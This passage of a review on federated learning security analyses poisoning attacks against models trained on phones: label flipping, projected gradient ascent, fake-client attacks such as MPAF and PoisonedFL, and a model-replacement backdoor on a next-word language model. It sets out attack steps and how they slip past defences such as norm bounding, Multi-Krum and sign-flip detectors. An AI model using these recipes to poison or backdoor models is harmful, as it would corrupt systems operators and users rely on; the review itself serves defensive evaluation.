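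### Flipping labels without seeing the model

An attacker who cannot see the model can still mislabel data. Shejwalkar and colleagues used two versions of this attack. Static flipping changes labels by a fixed rule. In their handwriting task, which has 62 classes numbered 0 to 61, it replaces label y with 61 − y. In dynamic flipping, the attacker trains a substitute model on genuine data from the malicious clients, then gives each example the label to which that model assigns the lowest probability.

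Neither version was consistently better, so the reported result for each dataset is from whichever did more damage. Dynamic flipping was weaker when the substitute model's design differed from the real model's, which an outsider may not know. On a keyboard, the label is the next word, so flipping labels would mean typing words in an improbable order.

Label flipping is crude but takes little computation. Fang and colleagues tried a more sophisticated method that calculates the most harmful examples. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, that method took about ten days to produce poisoned data for part of a digit-recognition task and was still ineffective.

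To make label flipping stronger, Shejwalkar and colleagues gave each malicious client much more data than an honest client has. They pooled the data from all malicious clients, added random noise to create more examples, and flipped the labels. This made the updates larger and raised the model's error more, probably because training changes the model after each small batch. A client with 1,000 times as many examples takes about 1,000 times as many steps, so it can move the model much further in the wrong direction.

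The table shows roughly how many steps a client would take with the researchers' batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data.

| Task | Honest client's average | 100 times the average | Largest poisoned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 20 examples, 10 steps | 2,000 examples, 1,000 steps | 20,000 examples, 10,000 steps |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 50 examples, 14 steps | 5,000 examples, 1,250 steps | 50,000 examples, 12,500 steps |

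Long updates help the attacker under plain averaging, but not under every defence. Against norm bounding, the attack was effective only when a high share of clients, such as 10%, was malicious. Multi-Krum rejected most poisoned updates from clients with even slightly more data than average. In the handwriting task, the attacker had to use no more than about ten flipped examples to get past it.

A robust aggregator may not be necessary against this kind of attack. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that if attackers change only labels and clients' data differ enough, the error under plain averaging is within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee. In its experiments, robust aggregators do not always do better than plain averaging. The result may well be relevant to phones, which hold very different data,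 but it does not cover attackers who also invent the inputs.

### Capping each client's data

If a malicious client can strengthen its attack by adding examples, the provider can limit how many examples each client uses. Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend this as a simple and highly effective defence. They assume an attacker can realistically use at most 100 times as many examples as the average honest client, partly because a phone can process little data in a short round. Within that limit, they found that label flipping had a negligible effect under norm bounding, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean.

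Their evidence is less clear for plain averaging. They call the effect on handwriting and photographs negligible when no more than 1% of clients are malicious, even if the poisoned sets are 1,000 times the average size. But elsewhere they report that poisoned sets of about that size lowered the handwriting model's accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points when only 0.1% of clients were malicious. They also describe the effect as "non-trivial and dataset dependent". A cap limits the number of harmful training steps, but these results do not show how much accuracy it preserves.

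A cap on the number of training examples per phone works well against data poisoning because the phone still runs the genuine training code, which can enforce the cap. An attacker who has replaced that code can ignore the cap, since the server cannot see how much data a phone holds. For Gboard, a separate cap would probably add little, because equal weighting and clipping already limit what an attacker can gain from extra examples.

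### Choosing harmful examples from honest data

*BadSampler* describes an attack that changes neither the examples nor their labels. Training code normally picks examples at random, but the attacker replaces that step with one that favours the hardest examples, so that the model fits them at the expense of what it learned before. One version picks from a pool of the hardest examples, identified using a substitute model. The other uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose the most harmful examples.

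On CIFAR10 with plain averaging, the attack cut accuracy from 59% to about 40%, while a simple label-flipping attack cut it only to 57%. Three defences, trimmed mean, Krum and FLTrust (which gives each update a trust score), reduced the loss to between 7 and 10 points. The attacker never has to alter the data. This is no advantage on phones, where nobody inspects the data, but it could matter more in an organisation that checks its records.

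The researchers present the attack as practical in production settings, and their table of those settings looks like a copy of the one by Shejwalkar and colleagues. But their table raises the maximum malicious share for data poisoning from 0.1% to 10% and lowers the smallest population of devices from about 1,000 to about 10. The experiments used 100 clients, 5 or 10 of them malicious, and selected 10% of clients per round. These settings fall within the altered ranges but not the original ones, so the experiments don't test the attack under realistic conditions for phones. Reducing the malicious share from 10% to 5% lowered the loss under plain averaging from 18 or 19 points to 7 or 9, so the effect at 0.1% could be very small.

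The attack also needs more access than its description as data poisoning suggests. The attacker must replace part of the training code, which the researchers suggest could happen while someone develops or maintains the system. An attacker who can do that on a phone could probably replace the update as well, so the relevant ceiling is the 0.01% for model poisoning. The experiments exceeded it by a factor of at least 500. Someone without access to the code could delete all but the hard examples from a phone, which might have a similar but weaker effect, but the researchers did not test this.

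## Simulations of untargeted attacks with few compromised clients

Model poisoning gives an attacker more freedom than data poisoning, but the attacker can probably do it on far fewer phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated both kinds of attack with 0.01% to 10% of clients compromised. Their results are the main experimental evidence that untargeted attacks are a minor threat to models trained on phones. That evidence is fairly strong for systems that clip updates and much weaker for systems that use plain averaging.

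### The simulated clients

Companies keep the data from real deployments private, so the researchers divided three public datasets among simulated clients. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits from 3,400 writers, in 62 classes. The researchers split each writer's images into ten parts to get 34,000 clients. CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Purchase contains shopping records, each with 600 yes-or-no features, which the model sorts into 100 classes.

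| Task | Clients | Average examples per client | Malicious clients at 0.01% | Malicious clients at 0.1% | Malicious clients at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 20 | 3.4 | 34 | 340 |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 37 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |

Each client received a different mix of classes to reflect the differences between real users' data. The server selected 25 to 50 clients per round, and training on FEMNIST lasted 500 rounds.

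On FEMNIST and Purchase, the average client holds less data than the 50 to 1,000 examples that the researchers consider practical for phones. This may have made the test harder for the defences. With 1% of clients malicious on CIFAR10, attacks on norm bounding did less damage when honest clients had more data. The researchers explain that extra data improves honest updates but not the attack. On FEMNIST, an easier task, the amount of data made no difference to the defences.

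### Projected gradient ascent

Earlier attacks chose a harmful direction by formula. Fang and colleagues, for example, took the average honest update and reversed the sign of every entry. Shejwalkar and colleagues instead found the direction by training the model to increase its loss, a method they called projected gradient ascent.

1. The attacker computes honest updates from the genuine data on the malicious clients and notes their average length.
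2. Starting from the current global model, the attacker trains it to make more errors. They either step in the opposite direction to each honest gradient or train on wrong labels, whichever does more damage on that dataset.
3. They subtract the current model from the damaged one to get a poisoned update.
4. They rescale this update to the average honest length, which is the "projection" in the name.
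5. They try a range of multipliers. For each one, they simulate the server's combining rule and measure how far the result moves from the honest average. They keep the multiplier that moves it furthest, and every malicious client in the round sends the same update.

The attacker knows which rule the server uses, so the researchers could simplify the last two steps for some rules.

| Server's rule | How the attacker sets the length of the update |
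|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Multiplies it by an enormous number, such as 10²⁰ |
| Norm bounding | Makes it exactly as long as the server's limit, which the attacker is assumed to know |
| Multi-Krum | Uses the largest multiplier at which the rule still selects every malicious update |
| Trimmed mean | Uses the multiplier that moves the result furthest |

Under trimmed mean, a larger multiplier soon stops helping the attacker. Suppose five honest clients send 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 for one parameter, which average 1.0. If a malicious client sends −59, the server drops the lowest and highest values, −59 and 1.4, and the other four average 0.9. The attacker would get the same result by sending −1. The damage depends on how much the honest updates differ, so trimmed mean is weaker when clients have very different data.

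### Plain averaging

The introduction to the paper reports the following accuracies under plain averaging, with each attack at its supposed ceiling.

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust when the share of malicious clients is realistic. However, the paper is inconsistent about some of these figures. Its results section gives a loss on FEMNIST of about 2 points for model poisoning, not 10, and about 5 points for data poisoning, not 2. It also gives a slightly different accuracy without an attack, 82.3%. For Purchase, the accuracy without an attack is 81.2% in the appendix but 85.4% in the introduction. The FEMNIST discrepancy matters most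 because a 2-point loss might be tolerable, unlike a 10-point loss.

Luck could account for a gap of that size. An attacker who multiplies an update by 10²⁰ needs to be selected only once to destroy the model, and the researchers acknowledge that a single selected client will "prevent any further learning". But attack impact is calculated only from the model's best round, so the result depends almost entirely on when the server first selects a malicious client. With 50 clients per round and a malicious share of 0.01%, the first selection comes within 58 rounds in a quarter of training runs. In another quarter, it comes after round 277 or not at all. The model would have learned far more by round 277 than by round 58.

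The accuracies for model poisoning are therefore those of the model before the first malicious update arrived. But about 92% of runs on FEMNIST would later receive one and end with a useless model.

The researchers present their findings as directly contradicting earlier work, which held that plain averaging cannot converge with even one malicious client. But once the server selects a malicious client, their attack behaves much as Blanchard and colleagues predicted. When 1% of clients were malicious, the server selected one early, and model poisoning was, in the researchers' words, "extremely effective" against plain averaging.

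The lowest malicious share, 0.01%, is also a problem because it amounts to a tenth of a client on CIFAR10, which has 1,000 clients, and half a client on Purchase. The paper reports results for both without explaining how they were simulated. If the number of malicious clients was rounded up to one, the true shares were 0.1% and 0.02%. Alternatively, each selected client may have been made malicious with a probability of 0.01%, which would imitate a much larger population. That would be a reasonable method, but the outcome of any one run would again depend heavily on luck. Only FEMNIST had enough clients to test 0.01% directly, with three or four malicious clients.

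The paper's claims about plain averaging seem to have become more cautious between versions. The abstract of the first version described federated learning as highly robust "even without any defenses". The second version attributes this robustness to simple, low-cost defences, which the evidence supports much better.

### Norm bounding, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean

With any of the three defences, no attack reduced accuracy by more than 1 point at the supposed ceilings on the share of malicious clients. Losses mostly stayed below 1 point even when 1% of clients were malicious, which is 100 times the ceiling for model poisoning. Choosing the best round hides less of the damage when these defences are used, because no single update can destroy the model.

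| Malicious share | Model poisoning under plain averaging | Model poisoning under the three defences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 or 10 points lost on FEMNIST, about 4 on CIFAR10 and 9 on Purchase | At most 1 point lost |
| 1% | Severe damage | Usually less than 1 point lost |
| 10% | Severe damage | Noticeable damage, with norm bounding holding up as well as the others |

Multi-Krum and trimmed mean are proven to tolerate up to about 25% malicious clients, but in the simulations both lost accuracy at 10%. At that share, trimmed mean lost more accuracy on FEMNIST than norm bounding, which had no such proof. On CIFAR10, the two lost about the same amount.

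A simple calculation suggests why 0.01% does so little under norm bounding and 10% does so much more. Let r be the length of the average honest update, divided by the clipping limit. Suppose every malicious client sends an update of the maximum length in exactly the opposite direction. In an average round, honest clients contribute (1 − M) × r and malicious clients contribute M, so the model moves backwards only if

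M > r / (1 + r)

Early in training, honest clients largely agree on how the model should change. If r is 0.5, the attacker needs a third of the clients. Later, honest updates point in different directions and partly cancel out, so r falls. The attacker needs about 9% of clients if r is 0.1, and only 0.1% if r is 0.001. But as the model gets worse, honest clients agree more about how to repair it, so r rises again and the decline stops. A very small share of malicious clients could therefore keep a model slightly below its best accuracy without ruining it.

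The longest simulation is consistent with these results. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran training for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, using the strongest model-poisoning attack against each defence. The attacks did not affect Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, and accuracy kept improving. Norm bounding lost less than 5 points of accuracy.

The 5,000-round simulation was a much harder test than the 500-round runs. The attacker's expected total push (M × T × limit) is 5 times the limit, compared with 0.05 times the limit for a malicious share of 0.01% over 500 rounds. Real training can also be long. Gboard's Brazilian Portuguese model trained for 3,600 rounds, so an attacker with 0.01% of the phones could expect a total push of 0.36 times the limit, about a fourteenth of the push in the 5,000-round simulation.

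The researchers treat the loss of less than 5 points as evidence that the attack cannot break norm bounding. But they argue elsewhere that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82%, a loss of 3 to 7 points, would be significant for a production system, so a loss of 4 points might still matter. Norm bounding prevents collapse, but an attacker with ten times the supposed ceiling and a long training run might still do commercially useful damage.

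These results also assume that the server enforces the limit. If only the phone's software clips the updates, as in Gboard's published procedure, the results for plain averaging are the relevant ones for model poisoning.

### What the defences cost

Norm bounding takes little computation because the server only has to measure the length of each update. The work is proportional to the number of parameters, as it is for plain averaging. Trimmed mean has to sort the clients' values for every parameter. Multi-Krum compares each update with every other, so doubling the number of clients in a round roughly quadruples the work.

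In a round with 5,000 clients and a model of 10 million parameters, the server processes 50 billion numbers to measure the length of every update. Multi-Krum compares about 12.5 million pairs of updates, which takes 125 trillion comparisons of individual numbers, or 2,500 times as many operations.

Shejwalkar and colleagues write that such defences require too much computation to use in production. That seems too strong for a model of this size. A modern machine-learning chip can perform tens of trillions of simple operations per second, so it could probably finish the comparisons in well under a minute. Training rounds for Google's 2019 keyboard model took more than two minutes on average. Memory is a more serious obstacle, since 5,000 updates of this size would need about 200 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

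Some defences also make the model worse when nobody is attacking. The researchers measured this on CIFAR10 with 1,000 clients.

| Combining rule | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging, norm bounding or trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median of each parameter | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum keeps only one client's update in each round, which discards almost everything the others have learned. A provider that adopted it to prevent a loss of a few points of accuracy would immediately lose 40. Two methods with a mathematical guarantee for each prediction reached only 74.2% and 64.1% accuracy. For phones, where the share of malicious clients is probably tiny, an elaborate defence could easily reduce accuracy more than an attack would. Norm bounding avoids this problem, at least with a sensible limit.

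### A test with 342,477 clients

The 2022 simulations did not include a language task, although the best-documented deployments are keyboards. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) included one, using text from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. Each of 342,477 users was a client, and the server selected 50 per round. Two of the five researchers, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, had also worked on the 2022 paper.

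Khan and colleagues tested plain averaging against the attack by Fang and colleagues. The attack did significant damage when 20% of clients were malicious. Khan and colleagues report that it had no effect when less than 5% were malicious, although a few lines later they give the threshold for zero impact as 2%. Both figures are far above the 0.01% at which the 2022 simulations had already found some damage. They point out this difference and use it to argue for testing defences on large datasets designed for federated learning.

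However, population size cannot explain the difference, because the chance of selecting a malicious client depends on the share of clients that are malicious and the number selected per round. With just under 5% of clients malicious, more than 90% of rounds would include at least one, and any of those clients could have destroyed the model with a large enough update.

The attack must therefore have been weaker, or something else in the training must have limited its effect. Fang and colleagues designed their attack to get past robust aggregators, so it normally keeps updates small enough to look plausible. The paper does not specify how much it scaled them when attacking plain averaging. At least one of its experiments also used Adam on the server, which could have limited the effect of a very large update. If the Stack Overflow experiment also used Adam, its result applies to a system with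 some built-in protection.

The test is good evidence that a few clients sending plausible-looking updates do little harm to a large language task. This is useful because norm bounding forces an attacker to keep updates short. The test does not show that an operator can safely leave update length unlimited.

Khan and colleagues also found that how robust a defence appears depends greatly on the task. With 20% of clients malicious, trimmed mean lost less than 1 point on MNIST, a simple handwritten-digit test, but as much as 50 points on CIFAR10. Training was more resistant when it reached high accuracy in fewer rounds, because the attacker had less time. For both reasons, the exact losses in these simulations may not apply to a keyboard model.

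### Recent attacks and the shares they need

XFED, a 2026 attack by Mouri and colleagues, addresses a weakness of earlier model poisoning attacks, most of which require malicious clients to exchange information to agree on an update. With XFED, each infected device works alone, without information about the server's defence or contact with a control server that investigators could find.

1. It computes an honest update from its own data.
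2. It compares the global models it has received and records how much each parameter changed from one to the next.
3. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the typical deviation from that median. The length of the resulting list of numbers is its estimate of how far it can safely depart from an honest update.
4. It moves its honest update backwards by that distance and sends the result.

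Suppose the honest update has length 5 and the estimated distance is 8. In the stronger version of the attack, the device sends an update of length 3 in the opposite direction. This is shorter than an honest update, so a check on length alone would not flag it.

The attack did a lot of damage when 20% of clients were malicious. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy by 7 to 81 points, depending on how the server combined updates. In a simulation with 50,000 clients and 500 selected per round, it lowered accuracy by more than 20 points under trimmed mean and more than 15 under Multi-Krum. Mouri and colleagues averaged accuracy over the last 10% of rounds, so their measure would show whether a model collapsed late in training, unlike the one from 2022.

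The most effective defence was FLTrust, which compares clients' updates with one the server computes from a small trusted dataset. The researchers object that holding client data on the server violates a basic principle of federated learning. But a provider could build such a dataset from public text or paid volunteers, without using its users' data.

These results reveal weaknesses in several defences, but they are weak evidence about attacks on phones, where the realistic share of malicious clients is far smaller. In the simulation with 50,000 clients, 10,000 were malicious. On MNIST, the researchers also varied the share from 1% to 30% and found that the damage generally grew with it. Even 1% is 100 times the 0.01% ceiling for model poisoning. Malware that works without coordination may be easier to run, but it still has to reach the phones and keep passing attestation.

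Mouri and colleagues did not test ordinary norm bounding, but they tested Clipped-Clustering, which clips updates and then keeps the largest group of similar ones. It lost more than 40 points in the simulation with 50,000 clients. The grouping may be the cause, since keeping the wrong group gives malicious clients even more influence. Norm bounding keeps every client's updates, so it cannot fail this way.

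XFED would also be harder to run on phones than in the simulations. The paper describes a server that sends every new model to all clients, so a malicious device can see how the model changes from round to round. A Gboard phone receives the model only when it takes part in training. In the published training runs, each phone took part at most three to eight times, with at least two days between rounds. It would see many rounds of changes at once and would probably overestimate how far its update could deviate without being detected. Infected phones could share their observations, but that would require the coordination that XFED is designed to avoid.

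Other recent work also focuses on defeating stronger defences. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that newer robust aggregators, which typically add clipping or filtering, are still vulnerable to carefully designed attacks. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) starts from the observation that existing attacks do less damage than they could, based on an experiment using MNIST and trimmed mean, with one fake client for every five genuine ones. An attacker with that many clients has a much better chance of defeating a defence, but on a large phone network they would first have to get all of them past the provider's checks.

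## Simulations of attacks with injected fake clients

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, agreed with Shejwalkar and colleagues that few attackers could afford to compromise a large share of genuine clients. But they argued that attackers can get around this limit by creating fake clients, because one computer can emulate many phones.

Fake clients have no genuine data, which rules out most earlier attacks. Projected gradient ascent, for example, starts from honest updates that the attacker computes with the malicious clients' own data. Cao and Gong's attack, MPAF, requires only the current model, which the server sends to any fake client it selects.

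### MPAF: pulling the model towards a useless one

The attacker chooses a base model, which has the same design as the real model but performs badly. A model with random parameters will do. In every round, each selected fake client sends

update = λ × (base model − current model)

where λ is a large multiplier, one million in the main experiments.

If one parameter is 3 in the current model and −5 in the base model, the difference is −8, and each fake client sends −8 million. If ten fake clients and 1,000 genuine ones take part, the average is about −79,000. With a step size of 0.01, which Cao and Gong used for two of their three tasks, the parameter moves by about −790, far past the base model's value. In the next round the fake clients push even harder in the opposite direction, so the model never settles.

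Under trimmed mean, such exaggeration gains the attacker little, but the average of the remaining values still leans towards the base model.

Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine clients and expressed the number of fake clients as a percentage of the genuine ones, so their 10% means 100 fakes among 1,100 clients, or 9.1% of the total. One of their tasks used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing in ten classes.

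| Server's rule | Task | Fakes as % of genuine clients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | All three tasks | 1% | Random guessing |
| Trimmed mean | Purchase | 10% | 32 points lost |
| Trimmed mean | Purchase | 25% | 49 points lost |
| Norm bounding, then trimmed mean | Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 17 points lost at the best limit |

The server in these tests was given the exact number of fake clients and trimmed that many values from each end, an advantage no real operator would have. Two cruder attacks, sending random noise and reversing the model's last change, lowered accuracy on Purchase by at most 4 points under trimmed mean with 10% fake clients. MPAF seems to be more effective because it uses a fixed target.

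Norm bounding only partly countered the attack. The best accuracy under attack was 68%, at a norm limit of about 100, compared with 85% with no attack and no limit. Lower limits reduced the attack's effect but also made the model much less accurate without an attack. Training lasted only 200 rounds, so some of that lost accuracy may have come from honest clients learning more slowly, and more rounds could have recovered it.

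Cao and Gong also object to the claim that plain averaging is robust when few genuine clients are compromised. They argue that security depends on the worst case, and that one compromised client could ruin the model if the server selected it near the end of training. They concede that this is improbable, but it may be more likely than they suggest. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server selects 50 per round, the chance of selecting at least one in the last 50 rounds is 22%, and with 5,000 per round it is almost certain.

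### PoisonedFL: pushing in one direction throughout training

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, a 2025 paper that Gong also worked on, reports that MPAF and other attacks partly undo their own damage because they often push a parameter up in one round and down in the next. In a simulation on MNIST with trimmed mean, more than 35% of the entries in MPAF's updates changed sign from one round to the next.

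The effect was even clearer in the attack by Fang and colleagues. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, only about 10% of its entries changed sign each round, and the model made many errors. In the last 1,500 or so rounds, more than 40% changed sign and the model recovered.

Keeping a consistent direction matters most when the server limits the size of each push. If an attacker can move a parameter by 0.1 per round, 6,000 rounds of pushes in the same direction move it by 600, while pushes in random directions typically move it only about 8. The attacker's total push under norm bounding reaches M × T × limit only if the direction stays constant, and the new attack, PoisonedFL, comes much closer to this than earlier attacks did.

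1. Before the attack, the attacker decides at random whether to push each parameter up or down, and never changes these directions.
2. In each round, they look at how the model changed in the previous round and subtract an estimate of the fakes' own contribution. The rest suggests which parameters honest clients are changing most, and the attacker copies those proportions.
3. They set the length of the update to a multiple of the distance the model moved in the previous round. The multiple starts at 8.
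4. They check whether the model has moved in the chosen directions over the last 50 rounds more than chance would explain. If it hasn't, the server has probably been discarding the updates, so they reduce the multiple by 30%, but never below 0.5.

Moving a trained network far enough in almost any random direction makes it useless, so the attacker doesn't have to work out which direction is harmful. The attacker also runs all the fake clients and can easily coordinate them by having them send the same update.

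The main experiments added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones. The fakes equaled 20% of the genuine clients, which is the figure given in the paper, and 16.7% of all clients. The server selected 10% of clients per round, and training lasted 6,000 to 10,000 rounds. The table shows the accuracy under norm bounding.

| Task | No attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.7% | 69.0% | 9.7% |
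| Fashion-MNIST | 84.4% | 56.3% | 13.7% |
| Purchase | 91.7% | 74.0% | 29.3% |
| CIFAR10 | 65.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Multi-Krum stopped MPAF almost completely, with losses of about 1 point or less, but losses under PoisonedFL were 55 to 73 points. Across five tasks and nine combining rules or other defences, including plain averaging, PoisonedFL reduced the model to roughly random guessing in 29 of 45 cases.

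The lowest share of fake clients tested in the paper was 1%, on CIFAR10. PoisonedFL did less damage with fewer fake clients. The paper reports that at 5% the attack broke most of the defences, but not Multi-Krum or another filter, FLAME. It does not claim that the attack broke most of them at 1%.

Even the 1% test gave the attacker far more influence than they would probably have on a large phone network. Twelve fakes among 1,212 clients over 10,000 rounds have an expected total push of about 99 times the clipping limit. For an attacker with 0.01% of the phones in Gboard's Brazilian Portuguese model, the expected total was 0.36 times the limit. The best evidence for shares as low as 0.1% is still the 5,000-round simulation by Shejwalkar and colleagues, where the model lost less than 5 points with norm bounding. It used a different attack, so it doesn't rule out a larger loss if the attacker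 keeps pushing in a constant direction.

In each round, the experiments set the clipping limit to the average length of the genuine updates, which may also have helped PoisonedFL. Genuine updates usually get longer when a model gets worse, because there is more to correct, so damaging the model would have raised the limit and allowed larger malicious updates. A fixed limit, such as the 5 that Google used for British English, would not rise.

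### How well the results hold up

Mouri and colleagues compared both attacks with their own, again with fakes equal to 20% of clients, and found much weaker effects. On Fashion-MNIST, PoisonedFL lowered accuracy by 4 points under Multi-Krum and 25 under trimmed mean, compared with 62 and 70 in the original paper. MPAF lowered it by only 3 points under Multi-Krum and 1.5 under trimmed mean.

Mouri and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, so they had little reason to find the strongest settings for PoisonedFL. But the length of training may explain much of the difference. Their Fashion-MNIST simulation had 40 clients and lasted 250 rounds, while the original PoisonedFL simulation lasted 6,000. PoisonedFL works by accumulating small changes to the model, which takes many rounds, and it must measure its success over 50 rounds before it can adjust reliably. Published Gboard models trained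 for 530 to 3,600 rounds, more than in one simulation and fewer than in the other, so neither result applies directly to them.

An operator could also look for clients whose updates are suspiciously consistent. The PoisonedFL paper tested a detector that counts how many entries of each client's update change sign between rounds. It caught the fakes reliably until they began to flip some signs at random. Once they flipped more than about 8%, it missed all of them, and the attack still ruined the model. The detector would be harder to use on phones, because the same client rarely takes part in consecutive rounds and the server may not be allowed to keep a record of it.

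### The hybrid attack: a few real clients and many fakes

Mozaffari and colleagues argue that researchers have split into two groups with incompatible assumptions. One assumes that the attacker compromises a few genuine clients, and the other that the attacker adds many fake clients without any data. Mozaffari and colleagues treat these as two ends of a spectrum and propose a hybrid attack between them.

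1. The attacker compromises a few genuine clients and collects their data.
2. They train an image generator on this data and use it to make synthetic examples for the fake clients.
3. In each round, they compute honest-looking updates from the synthetic data of 25 fakes.
4. They use these updates to work out how far a malicious update can deviate without the server's rule stopping it. The compromised and fake clients all send the result.

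Mozaffari and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR10 with about 1,000 genuine clients, 25 clients per round and 2,000 rounds. They used MPAF for the attack with only fake clients. In the table, 10% of all clients are malicious, and accuracy is the model's highest in any round.

| Attack | Assumed cost | Norm bounding, limit 0.5 | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.9% | 83.4% |
| 112 fakes | $112 | 52.5% | 82.1% |
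| 1 compromised, 110 fakes | $111 | 49.5% | 48.2% |
| 3 compromised, 108 fakes | $300 | 46.2% | 36.7% |
| 5 compromised, 106 fakes | $500 | 44.8% | 35.7% |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 41.7% | 34.2% |

Under norm bounding, fake clients without data did about 70% as much damage as compromised clients. Under Multi-Krum, they did almost none until the attacker obtained data from one genuine client. The loss then rose from 1 point to 35, even though that client had only one picture of an aeroplane and none from three of the ten classes, and the generator produced little more than noisy copies of the aeroplane.

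With five compromised clients, the attack lowered accuracy under Multi-Krum by 48 points when the generator supplied the fake clients' pictures, but by only 6.5 points when the fake clients used plain copies of the stolen pictures. Mozaffari and colleagues suggest that the copies produced updates too similar for the attacker to find an effective one.

A real attacker might not need to compromise any users to get data. Mozaffari and colleagues note that suitable public data could replace the stolen data, and an attacker could also generate data by using the app normally on one phone of their own. Multi-Krum's success against fake clients without data therefore gives operators little reassurance.

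### What the prices and percentages depend on

The costs in the table are based on assumptions rather than market prices. They assume that a device in a botnet costs $1 and that 1% of devices have the target application, so 100 genuine clients require 10,000 devices. If half of the devices had the application, using fake clients would save the attacker less than half of the money.

Compromising real clients has another difficulty. If an application has 1,000 clients and 1% of devices have it installed, there are about 100,000 devices in total. An attacker who bought 10,000 of them at random would need a botnet that included a tenth of all devices. Finding that many infected devices could be harder than paying for them. An attacker who injects fake clients doesn't face this problem.

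The damage depends greatly on the task. On FEMNIST, with the same limit and share of malicious clients, fake clients reduced accuracy from 86.4% to 83.9%, and compromised clients reduced it to 81.5%. These losses could still matter commercially, but they are far smaller than those on CIFAR10.

Raising the limit from 0.5 to 2 on CIFAR10 improved accuracy without an attack from 78.9% to 83.7%. With 10% fake clients, however, accuracy at the looser limit fell to 25.7%, which is 27 points lower than at the tighter one. An operator who thinks such an attack is very unlikely could reasonably choose the looser limit.

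A fixed limit also protects less late in training. With the limit at 0.5, honest updates on CIFAR10 were shorter than the limit by about round 1,500, while malicious updates stayed at it, so each fake client had more influence on the average than an honest one. An operator could lower the limit as honest updates shrink, but Mozaffari and colleagues tested only fixed limits. They also did not test malicious shares below 5%.

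### Whether operators should expect fake clients

The MPAF and PoisonedFL papers both treat emulated phones as a practical threat. The PoisonedFL paper gives Google's next-word prediction as an example and describes a hypothetical attacker running emulators on a laptop. It assumes that such systems are open, so any client can join. Google's system is a poor example because it already used attestation in 2019. Neither paper reports enrolling an emulated client in a real system.

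Using real phones would not solve the attacker's problem. For Gboard's Portugal model, the attacker would need about 41,500 extra phones to reach the 5% at which PoisonedFL broke most defences. At $25 each, they would cost about $1 million. More importantly, both attacks are model poisoning, so every phone would have to run altered software that still passed attestation, unless one compromised phone could obtain attestations for many fakes.

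Shejwalkar and colleagues leave fake clients out of their simulations and advise a provider with millions of fake accounts to fix its attestation first. The advice is sensible because keeping fakes out protects against every attack that depends on them, while the simulations show that a rule that stops one attack can fail badly against another.

But the advice is not evidence that operators follow it. Fake clients would also be harder to notice in a small app than the reference to millions of accounts suggests. With 100,000 genuine clients, an attacker needs 5,000 fakes to reach 5%, and an operator could mistake them for ordinary growth.

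Mozaffari and colleagues take a middle position, ruling out large numbers of fake clients for Gboard and Siri but not for applications built on third-party code. Mouri and colleagues likewise expect client verification to limit fake clients in secure deployments. Distinguishing between types of deployment seems right, although the distinction depends more on whether the operator enforces device checks than on who wrote the code.

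| Deployment | Are large numbers of fakes realistic? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large phone apps with strict attestation, such as Gboard | Probably not | Emulators should fail, and real phones would need altered software that passes |
| Phone apps that accept any device | Yes | One computer can run many emulated clients |
| Cameras, routers and TV boxes without device checks | Yes | A botnet's owner can install the application on devices that lack it |
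| Consortia of hospitals or banks | Rarely | Members usually verify each other before training |

The PoisonedFL paper acknowledges the point in the last row and leaves a realistic account of attacks on such consortia to future work. The simulations are most relevant to the second and third rows. Operators of those deployments cannot rely on the 0.1% and 0.01% ceilings, which describe compromised clients, and may face fake-client shares of 5% or more from an attacker with a modest budget.

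## Backdoor experiments under norm bounding and with rare inputs

Shejwalkar and colleagues left backdoors out of their simulations, partly because they considered untargeted attacks harder to construct. Their reassuring results therefore do not apply to backdoors. The main experiments on backdoors and norm bounding date from 2018 to 2021, and their results at first seemed contradictory.

### Replacing the model in one round

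*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* introduced an attack called model replacement. The attacker trains a copy of the current model on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, so that it stays accurate but gives the attacker's answer on the chosen inputs. If w is the current model and X is the backdoored copy, the attacker sends

update = γ × (X − w)

Here γ is the boost factor, which equals the number of clients in the round if they all have equal weight. Late in training, when honest updates mostly cancel out, one boosted update is enough to replace the current model with X.

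The paper tested this on next-word prediction using comments from about 80,000 Reddit users, each acting as one client, with 100 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete the opening of a sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is", with a chosen word, such as "delicious". After the server selected one malicious client once, the success rate (the share of trigger inputs that get the attacker's answer) immediately rose to almost 100%. The model's ordinary accuracy did not change.

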